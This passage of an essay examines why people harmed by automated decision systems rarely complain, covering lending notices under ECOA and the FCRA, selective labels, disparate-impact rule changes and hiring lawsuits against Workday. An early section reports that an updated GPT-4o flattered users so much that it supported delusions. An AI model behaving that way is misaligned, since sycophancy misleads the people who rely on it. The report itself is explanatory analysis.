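# When the people an AI system harms do not know that one acted

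## What a complaint needs before it can change an AI system

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation makes or shapes a decision about a person. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, insurers to predict how much care a patient will need, and public agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it on other people. They are often separate organisations. The affected person, meaning anyone the system's output touches, may have no dealings with the developer and may never learn that software was involved in the decision. Other kinds of AI can also affect people without their knowledge, by setting the price on a shop's website or by writing a message that seems to come from a human.

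Companies repair or withdraw software partly because customers leave, people complain, lawyers sue and newspapers take an interest. These outside pressures help determine which behaviours of an AI system persist. A complaint alerts the company to a fault that its own tests may have missed and gives it a reason to fix it. A woman who loses a job because of a faulty screening score, but assumes that other candidates were stronger, does not know to complain about the score, so the company gets neither the information nor the reason to act from her.

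### The GPT-4o rollback

Pressure from complaints can work within days when the fault is easy to see. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users so much that it supported outright delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. For two days it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

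The Decoder's headline was *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), and VentureBeat describes widespread reports from users as well as concern from experts and former executives. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that several journalists had already approached him about the story. The complaints were at least part of what OpenAI considered when it decided to reverse the update, but its account does not separate their weight from that of its internal signals, so the episode can't show that complaints alone caused the reversal.

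The people who objected had several advantages. They knew that they were talking to an AI system and which one, and they could see the flattery on the screen. A single company had built the model, ran it and could restore the old one in a day.

Idaho used a formula to set budgets for recipients of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. When recipients challenged cuts to their budgets, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued instead that they had had no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) followed the case across fourteen years in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* and found that the state had still not fully implemented the replacement.

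People do not have to be an AI system's customers to force a change. In 2020, British school students forced the withdrawal of the algorithm that had set their A-level grades. This was one of several disputes that ended quickly among the 43 that Pi and colleagues studied. In those disputes, the harm was immediate, people could link it to a specific institutional decision, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. More generally, clear attribution (tracing a harm to the AI system that caused it) was associated with some form of remedy. However, a case qualified for the study only if identifiable challengers made demands of an identifiable opponent, so the sample excludes harms that nobody traced.

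### Naming, blaming, claiming

Sociologists of law had terms for explaining missing complaints long before anyone needed them for AI. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) begins with injuries that the injured do not perceive. Its example is a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and do not know it. Three steps can follow. Naming is recognising that an experience has injured you. Blaming is holding another person or organisation at fault and believing that something might be done about it, which turns the injury into a grievance. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever you think is responsible and asking for a remedy. If the other side refuses, even partly or by delaying, there is a dispute.

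Each step can fail without anyone deciding that it should. Shipyard workers who installed insulation once took for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. Felstiner and colleagues held that most grievances drop out at such early stages, well before a lawyer or an official hears of them, and that naming may be the critical stage. Kritzer later redrew the framework as a series of barriers and called the gap between being injured and perceiving the injury the "recognition barrier".

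People who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. An automated refusal encourages self-blame because the applicant assumes that his income was too low or his CV too thin, and a one-line rejection gives him no reason to think otherwise.

When one person publicly names a harm, others can also recognise that it happened to them. A woman whom Chicago police had strip-searched during a routine traffic stop described on television how she had won damages, and hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Similarly, the first person to trace a harm to a software system may do more to make later complaints possible than many people who suspect something and say nothing.

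Small-claims courts, fee waivers and legal aid help at the late stages, and Felstiner and colleagues suspected that such reforms mostly give further advantages to people who have already got as far as having a dispute. An appeal form for automated decisions is open to the same objection, because it serves people who already think that the decision was wrong and that somebody can undo it.

### Exit and voice

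In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation whose performance has slipped. People can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Exit costs the firm money but gives it little information about what went wrong. People who object can explain the problem, but this takes more effort than leaving. Beard, Macher and Mayo tested the idea on local telephone service in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, where a dissatisfied customer may complain, switch or remain loyal, and found considerable support for Hirschman's account.

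Only customers have those options. The people an automated decision system scores are often not customers at all, or at least not the developer's. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, needed separate categories for such people when they sorted 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI. Users are harmed by software they chose to use. Participants encounter the software while doing something else, such as applying for a job, and members of the public encounter it in a part of civic life they cannot opt out of, such as claiming a benefit.

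Leaving an AI system (exit) is much harder for some people than for others. A ChatGPT user can switch to a rival's chatbot. A job applicant can avoid an employer that uses the software, but only if she knows which employers use it. A benefit claimant cannot claim from another state. People who cannot leave can only complain (voice), which requires something to object to and someone to hear the objection.

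### Three kinds of not knowing

"People don't know that an AI system was involved" covers several different gaps, and closing one may do nothing to close the others.

A person may not know that anything has harmed her. A shopper who pays more than others for the same jar of peanut butter sees only her own price, so she has no grievance to attribute to an AI system. Telling her that the shop uses AI doesn't give her one unless she also learns what other people paid.

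A person may know about the harm but not about the software. A letter tells her that the bank has refused her loan, and she pictures a loan officer. She may well be angry with the bank, but she can't say that a model misread her record, or ask whether it misread other people's in the same way.

Someone harmed by an AI system may know that software was involved but not whose it was. A careers page may carry the employer's name while another company's model ranks the applicants. Companies can also dispute who is responsible. When a customer complained about misleading advice from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

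When the person harmed doesn't know that an AI system was involved, someone else usually does. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that in North Carolina the state can see a benefits system in its own inventory and the agency has a duty to give notice, but the claimant cannot enforce that duty. She can still use the general appeal against public assistance decisions, but only if she already believes the decision is wrong.

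Lawmakers have tried several kinds of disclosure. Notice before use tells a person in advance that an automated system will help decide about her. An explanation after a refusal tells her why she was refused and what part the system played. AI identity disclosure tells her that the writer or speaker she is dealing with is an AI system. All three mainly address the problem that she may not know software is involved. An explanation may also reveal an error if it is specific enough for her to notice false facts in it.

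### The complaint chain

The steps combine by multiplication, since each works only on the people who got through the one before:

*complaints that count = harmed people × share who recognise the harm × share of those who attribute it to AI × share of those who then complain × share of complaints that reach someone able to change the system*

In an invented example, an AI system harms 10,000 people, and half of them recognise the harm. Of those 5,000, one in ten (500) attribute it to AI, and one in twenty of those (25) complain. One complaint in five reaches somebody who can change the system, which makes 5. If a notice law raised the share who attribute the harm to AI from one in ten to nine in ten and changed nothing else, 45 complaints would reach somebody who can change the system.

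| Scenario (all numbers invented) | Recognise harm | Attribute to AI | Complain | Reach someone able to act | Complaints that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Notice works | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 45 |
| Notice works, but the newly informed seldom complain | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 0.014 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Notice works, but no complaint gets through | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

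The second row assumes that people who learn from a notice that an AI system acted will complain as often as the 500 who worked it out for themselves. The third row drops that assumption, because those 500 are probably more suspicious or better informed than the rest. If one in a hundred of the 4,000 people the notice adds complains, that makes 40 complaints on top of the original 25, and 13 of the 65 arrive where they can have an effect. Notice still helps, but much less than the second row estimates.

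Perfecting a single link can multiply the result by at most one divided by that link's present value. In the starting case, perfect recognition of harm would double the result, perfect routing would multiply it by five, and perfect attribution by ten. The largest possible gain, a factor of twenty, would come from getting everyone who knows what happened to act on it. With real numbers the order might be quite different. Whatever the order, a law that improves only attribution can raise the result only so far, and it cannot raise it at all where no complaint reaches the right party. Misrouting has been a problem under New York City's law on hiring tools.

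The number of complaints also doesn't show who receives them. If sixty employers use the same screening software, 45 complaints average less than one per employer, and an employer that receives one has no reason to see it as more than one applicant's disappointment.

Researchers can measure the shares at the later stages to some extent, because complaints leave written records. The shares at the early stages are harder to measure. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), commenting on this line of research in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, wrote that many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded". Felstiner and colleagues had seen another difficulty, which is that asking people about their symptoms may teach them that they are ill. They proposed using documents and aggregate data instead. An investigator can find house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the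 contracts. If a known dose of radiation gives 30 per cent of people cancer and only 10 per cent know that they are sick, then 20 per cent have cancer without knowing it. For an AI system, the equivalent would be an audit of its decisions, including the ones that nobody disputed.

Court records can badly understate how often ignorance keeps people from challenging an algorithmic decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, coded 168 legal cases about such decisions by the main barrier the challenger faced. That barrier was lack of access to evidence in 126 cases (75 per cent). It was opacity, meaning that the person did not know why the decision went as it did, in only 7 per cent. Stewart warns against treating ignorance as a minor problem on the basis of these figures, because people who don't know why a system refused them may never sue, and so never appear in the count.

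The same work is useful on the last link, which involves several obstacles. A person may receive an explanation but have no means of checking it. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or a forum with no standards for deciding who is right, or she may win and nobody corrects the record. Among cases that had ended, challengers who obtained at least partial evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart thinks that selection almost certainly explains much of that gap, and a single researcher did all the coding, so it would be wrong to expect that giving everyone evidence would raise their chances to 93 per cent. The gap does suggest that knowing an AI system acted is far from being able to prove that it acted wrongly.

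Even a successful complaint does not always put pressure on the system. Courts tend to turn a shared problem into individual payments, as Felstiner and colleagues observed of product-safety cases, where victims who wanted a safer product got money. Pi and colleagues found organisations using this to their advantage: they satisfy the person who complains by making an exception, but resist an audit or a change to the algorithm, so the software treats everyone else as before.

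Richards and colleagues did not find that incidents in the incident database led to more accountability when the developer and deployer were known. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the idea that attribution matters. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the greatest demand for legislation. Since the database's editors began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one. There was also tentative evidence that harmed organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do.

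The comparison counts against the view that attribution is enough, but I think it shows little about whether attribution is necessary, because every incident in the database had already been connected with AI and reported by a journalist. It can't show what happens to harms that nobody connects with AI. It would also count a company as not having responded if the company fixed its software without a public statement.

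### Complaints that never mention AI

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's scheme does not require the affected person to attribute the harm to an AI system, although the chain so far has assumed that she must. Blaming requires only that she hold somebody at fault. A claimant who writes "you have wrongly stopped my benefit" has named, blamed and claimed without mentioning software. The agency knows, or could find out, which software handled her file.

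For a complaint to lead to a change in an AI system, the deployer has to record the system's version, input data and recommendation for each decision. It also has to file complaints under the same case numbers as the decisions and note which complaints turned out to be justified. Someone then has to check whether the justified complaints cluster around one version, one data source or one group of people, and that person needs the authority to ask the developer for a change.

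In the invented example, keeping records that link complaints to the software could do nearly as much as notice. Without notice, 4,500 people recognise the harm but do not suspect AI. If one in twenty complains, the deployer receives 225 ordinary complaints. If it matches four-fifths of them to its software, it has 180, and if one in five of those reaches somebody able to act, that adds 36 to the 5 that mentioned AI from the start. A deployer that keeps no such records would learn nothing about its software from the 225 complaints.

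*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined Avola, a tool used by a Dutch city that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. The city lists Avola in a public register of its algorithms, but a complaint about a refusal goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. According to the city's own rights assessment, nobody tracked error metrics, and errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city passes incident reports to the contractor that built the tool, but a participant from a civil society group could not tell whether these concerned people's cases or were just technical logs.

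de Troya and colleagues concluded that complaints might stay separate, so that no one would spot a systematic error or request a correction. This was a hazard analysis, built from documents, interviews and workshops with eight participants. It describes a way in which the system could fail and does not report that it has done so, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. Still, it is a case where the AI's part was public and the link between complaint and software was missing anyway.

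A deployer may also trace the harm to a staff member and look no further. After a false facial-recognition match in Detroit led police to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". Pi and colleagues accept that such explanations are sometimes correct, but blaming staff does not change the software.

### Whose satisfaction counts

All this assumes that the deployer wants to find the fault, and it often has reason to. Stewart argues that giving people evidence also benefits organisations, because it exposes defects they would otherwise miss and reduces their legal risk. A deployer that bears the losses from a system's mistakes also has little need to wait for complaints from outsiders before raising the problem with the developer.

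The buyer and the affected person may be harmed by different mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 people apply for one job and the screening software wrongly discards 50 good candidates. The employer interviews some of the rest, hires somebody capable and renews the contract. The software has worked by the measure that keeps its developer in business. The 50 bear all the harm from its errors, but they have no contract to cancel. Selection pressure may be strong here, but it favours software that is cheap, quick and good enough for the employer. In other settings the buyer may even gain from the error, as when a wrongful refusal saves money and the person refused does not appeal.

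Even a user's own satisfaction can be misleading, as the GPT-4o update also shows. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. People had rated individual agreeable answers highly, but they objected to the overall behaviour that those ratings helped produce.

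ChatGPT's users could at least correct the signal they had helped to distort, because they kept using the product and saw the result. Many deployers get no such feedback. A lender learns that it should have refused a borrower when he stops paying, but when it wrongly refuses an applicant, she has no loan to repay and so no repayment record to reveal the mistake.

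## Loan refusals and the letter of reasons

In 1976 the US Congress required lenders to explain their refusals. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, opens with an extract from that year's Senate report. The senators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons, and expected applicants to learn where their credit standing was weak. American lenders have been sending these explanations for about fifty years, so credit is a good place to see how much an explanation helps someone whom software has wrongly refused.

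Suppose Dana asks a bank for a $15,000 car loan. The bank's software gives her application too low a score, and the bank refuses her without any member of staff looking at the file. This hypothetical case uses real rules.

### What the bank has to tell her

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency mainly responsible for Regulation B, the detailed rule that puts the Act into practice. The rule covers refusals in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

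Once the bank has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell Dana its decision. If it refuses her, it must do so in writing, name itself and its federal regulator, and include a standard paragraph about the ban on discrimination. The letter must also either give the bank's specific reasons or tell her that she can request them, so it may lawfully contain no reasons. If it contains none, she has 60 days to request them and the bank has 30 days to answer.

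The letter must give the principal reasons for the refusal. A bank does not comply if it tells Dana only that she fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The bank must name factors that its system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one even if Dana would not see how it relates to repayment (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). But the bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

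None of this requires the bank to tell Dana that a model decided. A letter that said only "you did not reach our score" would break the rule, although it would at least tell her that she had been scored. The bank can comply by listing "length of residence" and "balances on credit cards", which a loan officer could also have written without a model.

The bank has to know what part the software played in a refusal. If the software refuses an applicant outright, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If she passes the software's scoring but a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls between a fail and a pass and the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both. She receives a list of factors in every case, and the bank does not have to tell her which of these happened.

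Some applicants never get reasons. If the bank offers Dana $8,000 instead of $15,000 and she takes it, the bank does not have to explain why she couldn't have the rest. She may also apply through a website that sends her details to several lenders. If four refuse her and she accepts an expensive offer from a fifth, the four need not tell her anything.

### Picking the reasons

When a scoring system has refused someone, the CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the principal reasons, along with any other method that gives similar results. The bank can compare Dana's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It then names the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The invented scorecard below has a pass mark of 100.

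| Factor | Dana's points | Average, people at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 31 | 1 | 43 | 13 |
| Card balances | 10 | 20 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 16 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Time in job | 15 | 17 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 18 | 17 | −1 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 101 | 16 | 115 | 30 |

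If the bank gives two reasons, a letter based on the first comparison lists card balances and length of residence, and a letter based on the second lists payment record and card balances. Suppose a missed payment on Dana's file belongs to somebody else. Without it, she would have had 50 points for her payment record instead of 30, her total would have been 105, and the bank would have lent her the money. The second letter gives her a reason to check her payment record, but the first doesn't, because people who only just pass tend to have poor payment records too, so hers doesn't stand out.

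Many machine-learning models don't assign separate points to each factor, so the bank needs another way to work out which factors mattered. Consumer Compliance Outlook noted in 2021 that complex relationships between the inputs could make specific reasons hard to give. It also reported that, according to informal CFPB guidance, the existing rules were flexible enough because a lender may name a factor without making its effect clear to the applicant. This flexibility makes it easier for the bank to comply, but it may make the letter less useful to Dana.

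### The credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs the agencies that keep files on people and sell reports from them. The Act also covers reports to employers, in the U.S. Code's *§ 1681k. Public record information for employment purposes*, and job applicants have tried to bring hiring scores under it. The duties that help Dana are in § 1681m.

If the bank refused Dana even partly because of something in a credit report, it must tell her which agency supplied the report and give her any credit score it used, with information about that score. It must also tell her that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. If the letter includes a score, she knows that somebody made a calculation, but not whether it decided the outcome. The bank must also explain that the agency did not make the decision and can't give her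 the reasons for it, so she has to combine the bank's reasons with the agency's data herself.

In the scorecard example, this second Act can make up for the weaker letter. Dana may have no reason to suspect her payment record, but if she orders the report she will find a missed payment that isn't hers. To benefit, she has to read the letter closely, order the report, recognise the false entry, dispute it successfully and apply again. If half of the people who reached each step completed it, about 3 in 100 would complete all five.

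Even then, the correction only changes her file. Neither § 1002.9 nor § 1681m requires the bank to reopen her application, and the bank may never learn that it refused her because of a stranger's debt. If it did learn this, it would still have little reason to change its model, because the model treated the missed payment in her file as it would any other.

Lenders also use information that doesn't come from credit reporting agencies. If the bank refuses Dana because of information from another outside source and she asks about it in writing within 60 days, § 1681m requires the bank to disclose "the nature of the information". That part of the section doesn't give her a copy to check or a procedure for disputing the information. Lenders are interested in such sources, including bank-account cash flows, because they can help assess people with thin credit files.

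The FCRA covers some people who get a loan on bad terms. A lender that uses a credit report to give someone materially worse terms than many of its other customers can get must generally tell her so and name the agency that supplied the report. Unlike the refusal letter, this notice reaches a borrower who would not otherwise know that anything had gone against her.

### Errors Dana can catch

Researchers on explainable AI distinguish two things a refused applicant might want. She may accept the decision and want to know what to change before she applies again, which they call recourse. Or she may think the decision was wrong and want grounds for overturning it. The hope expressed in the Senate report, that applicants would learn about their own weaknesses, concerns recourse, and the letter serves that purpose reasonably well. For example, Dana reads "balances on credit cards" in her letter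 and pays off a card.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what Dana would need for the second. They judge the lender by its own standards, under which a refusal can be wrong in two ways. Dana might have repaid the loan, or her true chance of repaying, given the facts the bank considers, might have been above the bank's cut-off when the model put it below. A bank can make the first kind of error without being careless, because most people with a 20 per cent risk of default repay.

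Freiesleben and colleagues then identify three kinds of evidence that ought to make a lender reconsider. One is an error in the applicant's data that changes the result once corrected. Applicants can sometimes spot such an error from the refusal letter, as when a woman who has lived in the same house for twenty years sees "length of residence" given as a reason. But the bank has to name only the factor, not the value it used, so Dana would not learn from the word "income" that somebody had typed $28,000 instead of $82,000. Freiesleben and colleagues would let her see the data and run the model again with corrected figures.

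Another ground is that equally good models can disagree about the same person. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, and different choices can produce models that have the same overall accuracy but reach different decisions about particular people. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse Dana and 30 would approve her. If her data justify approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if they justify refusal, 30 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. This calculation assumes that her data are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Dana could not learn about the disagreement from a refusal letter, and most lenders would have to train extra models to discover it.

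The last ground is evidence the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Dana already has that evidence, but she needs to know that it would matter and to find someone at the bank with the power to act on it.

More detailed explanations alone would not solve the problem. Suppose Dana learned that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. That looks absurd, and it suggests that the model is wrong about somebody with a similar application, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that it does not show the model is wrong about Dana. The law requires the bank to tell her less than this, since the bank need not say in which direction a factor counted.

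So the two Acts work best against false data. A model that gives far too much weight to length of residence can lead a bank to refuse thousands of people, and the letters they receive will all be truthful. Dana reads that her length of residence counted against her, remembers that she moved last year, and concludes that the refusal was reasonable.

### Why the bank can't see its own wrongful refusals

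A bad model that applicants seldom catch can be hard for the lender to catch too, because refused applicants leave no repayment records. The lender loses money by turning away people who would have repaid, but it can't see who they were. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome, repaid or defaulted, and the lender sees it only for the loans it approves.

Take 1,000 invented applicants, of whom 845 would repay a loan and 155 would not. The bank could use either of two models.

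| | Model A | Model B | Can the bank see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 600 | Yes |
| Approved, then defaulted | 35 | 20 | Yes |
| Default rate among those approved | 5% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Refused | 300 | 400 | Yes |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 180 | 265 | No |

Model B cuts the default rate by a third, so it looks like an improvement in the usual report to management, but it also turns away 85 more people who would have repaid than Model A does. The bank can't work this out from its own records, because it doesn't know that 845 of the applicants would have repaid. Under Model A, it sees only 665 repaid loans and 35 defaults, and can't tell whether none, some or all of the 300 people it refused would have repaid.

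The bank does see that it made 100 fewer loans, and a manager with a sales target will want to know why. This puts some pressure on the bank to correct an overcautious model. How much depends on what the bank earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If it earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, Model A brings in $525,000 and Model B $500,000, so the bank has a reason to go back to A. If each default costs $8,000, Model A brings in $385,000 and Model B $420,000. The bank then does better with B, even though B refuses 85 more people who would have repaid. The two models break even when a default costs about 5.7 times what a repaid loan earns (85 divided by 15).

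The bank also can't tell from volume which refusals were mistakes. It would like a third model that finds some of the 180 good borrowers Model A misses, but it has no repayment records for them to build one with. If the bank trains its next model on past loans, the data will cover only people whom earlier models approved. If those models refused nearly everyone who had recently moved house, the new model will have very few recent movers to learn from, and the mistake may persist through several updates.

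A bank can estimate how many of the applicants it refuses would have repaid. It can lend to a small random sample of people it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay, or it can check how refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere got on. The first method costs the bank money when borrowers default. The second gives a skewed sample, because another lender saw a reason to approve those applicants.

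Dana can prove that a missed payment wasn't hers, but she can't prove that she would have repaid a loan she never received, so a complaint from her would do little to fill the gap.

### Complaints about a pattern

Comparing many decisions can reveal differences between groups that a single letter can't. Suppose 200 of the 845 good borrowers belong to an ethnic minority, and Model B wrongly refuses 120 of them (60 per cent) and 145 of the other 645 (22 per cent). Even if the bank sent each wrongly refused borrower an accurate letter, none of them would learn of this difference. The bank can't see those two percentages either, but it can estimate how often it approves each group, and a large gap in approval rates would be a reason to look further.

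In American law, a neutral-looking policy has a disparate impact if it falls much more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race or sex, whereas a disparate-impact claim needs no proof of intent. For almost fifty years, Regulation B stated that disparate impact could apply to lending, under the name "effects test". A practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by a less unequal method. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that if equally accurate models produce different loan decisions, one of them may well refuse fewer people from the minority. Under the old test, the bank would have found it hard to justify not using that model.

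The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces the effects test with a statement that ECOA does not provide for it. The final rule, dated 22 April and effective 21 July, followed an executive order for federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

The Bureau's main argument rests on ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, it stressed that the Fair Housing Act covers conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase about results. ECOA has no such phrase. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the Bureau does not read those words as referring to effects. The Bureau also points out that the original regulation relied entirely on what congressional committees had written. It worries that the test might lead lenders afraid of liability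 to consider race or sex when they design their policies, or to avoid new methods because they can't predict how each group will fare.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the Bureau received opposed the change. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets out the critics' case. The Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it strengthened ECOA in 1976. Congress then amended the Act several times without changing the effects test. The same Senate report that explained why lenders should give reasons also said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Bureau accepts that the committee reports support the critics' reading but gives them less weight than the text. The Supreme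 Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does, without much discussion of the Act's wording, and two have assumed so without deciding.

Opponents also argued that lenders' growing use of AI makes the test more necessary. I think the selective labels problem supports them. One industry commenter told the Bureau that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people and to drop policies that prevent this. Lenders do have that incentive, but they can act on it only when they can recognise good borrowers. Disparate-impact claims gave them a separate reason to investigate. It is harder to say whether the claims did so often enough to justify the cost of compliance. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, records that the Bureau had no data to quantify the savings it expected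 for lenders. The Bureau also acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

A complaint about a pattern can still have a legal basis, depending on the loan and the state. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans connected with a home, still allows disparate-impact claims. Several states, including New York, California and Illinois, also have strong credit discrimination laws. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, therefore warns lenders that they can still face disparate-impact liability. Someone could also bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA itself and ask the judge to reject the Bureau's reading, since courts now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the whole rule set aside, although NCLC notes that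 it did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

The Fair Housing Act doesn't help Dana because she wanted the loan for a car. Under the new federal rule, she would have to show that the bank chose or used a neutral factor as a stand-in for race, intending to disadvantage one group. A gap in approval rates might serve as initial evidence, but she would probably need the bank's internal documents to prove her case.

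Dana has one other argument, which does not depend on discrimination. If the bank's letters regularly name factors that its model did not use, the bank is breaking the rule on refusal letters, whoever the applicants are. The CFPB withdrew a large batch of guidance in May 2025, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its official commentary, and the 2026 rule did not change the section on refusal letters. Lenders must generally keep applications for 25 months, so a regulator or a court can compare her file with those of people the bank approved, which Dana cannot do herself.

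## Job applicants who sued Workday and Eightfold

A rejected job applicant in the United States usually learns even less than Dana did. Federal law does not generally require employers to explain a rejection, and many send only a short email thanking the applicant for their interest.

A job application may pass through another company's software before the employer sees it. Workday, a Californian developer, runs application pages on its customers' websites. One of its features, Candidate Skills Match, picks out the skills in the job posting and the applicant's CV and compares them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists the labels the feature gives the employer, including "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Each employer chooses whether to turn the feature on.

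Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software labels 60 of them "strong". The recruiter reads only those 60 CVs, hires one person and rejects the other 399 with one click. They all get the same email in the employer's name. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the recruiter read her CV, whether she failed a fixed requirement such as having a driving licence, or whether a low label meant that nobody opened her file. Workday told the court that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. That is true in this example in the sense that a person made the final click, but the software determined whose CVs that person read.

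### What a hundred rejections can show

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time. According to *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*, some rejections came within minutes or hours, including overnight, which he cited as evidence of automated screening. Four other applicants over 40 later joined the suit. They reported hundreds of applications with almost no interviews, and each described at least one "automated" rejection for a job whose requirements they said they met.

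A rejection at three in the morning does suggest automation, but an employer can automate rejections without AI. It can have its system turn away anyone who answers "no" to a question about a work permit. The system may also hold back emails that a recruiter approved in the afternoon, or the recruiter may work in another time zone. These invented figures for 1,000 rejections show how far speed helps:

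| | Within an hour | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI score counted against the applicant | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No AI score counted against the applicant | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All rejections | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

An AI score played a part in a third of the quick rejections, compared with a fifth of all rejections. A quick rejection is therefore some evidence that AI was involved, but an applicant who blamed AI for every quick rejection would be wrong two times out of three. Of the 200 people whom an AI score hurt, 160 were not rejected quickly, because a low score often leaves a CV at the bottom of a list until the recruiter has filled the job.

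The difference between AI and a fixed rule also matters legally. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing Mobley's case, wrote that Workday would not be liable if its software merely applied the employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet could. The fastest rejections may come from fixed rules, so the applicants who received them may have some of the weakest cases.

A run of 100 rejections is more surprising for an applicant with better chances. If she has a 5 per cent chance of an interview each time, the chance that all 100 applications fail is about 0.6 per cent, and a run like Mobley's needs explaining. If she has a 2 per cent chance each time, the chance that they all fail rises to about 13 per cent. Even at 5 per cent, if a million people each made 100 applications, about 5,900 would fail every time through bad luck alone.

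These figures treat each application as independent, but the same CV goes to every employer, and shared software could repeat the same mistake at each one. If ten recruiters each overlook a good CV 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten will overlook it about six times in a million. If all ten rely on one model that overlooks the same 30 per cent of good CVs for every employer, all ten will overlook it 30 per cent of the time. A long run of rejections therefore suggests a common cause, which might be the software, but might also be a gap in the CV that puts off most recruiters or a prejudice that many of them share.

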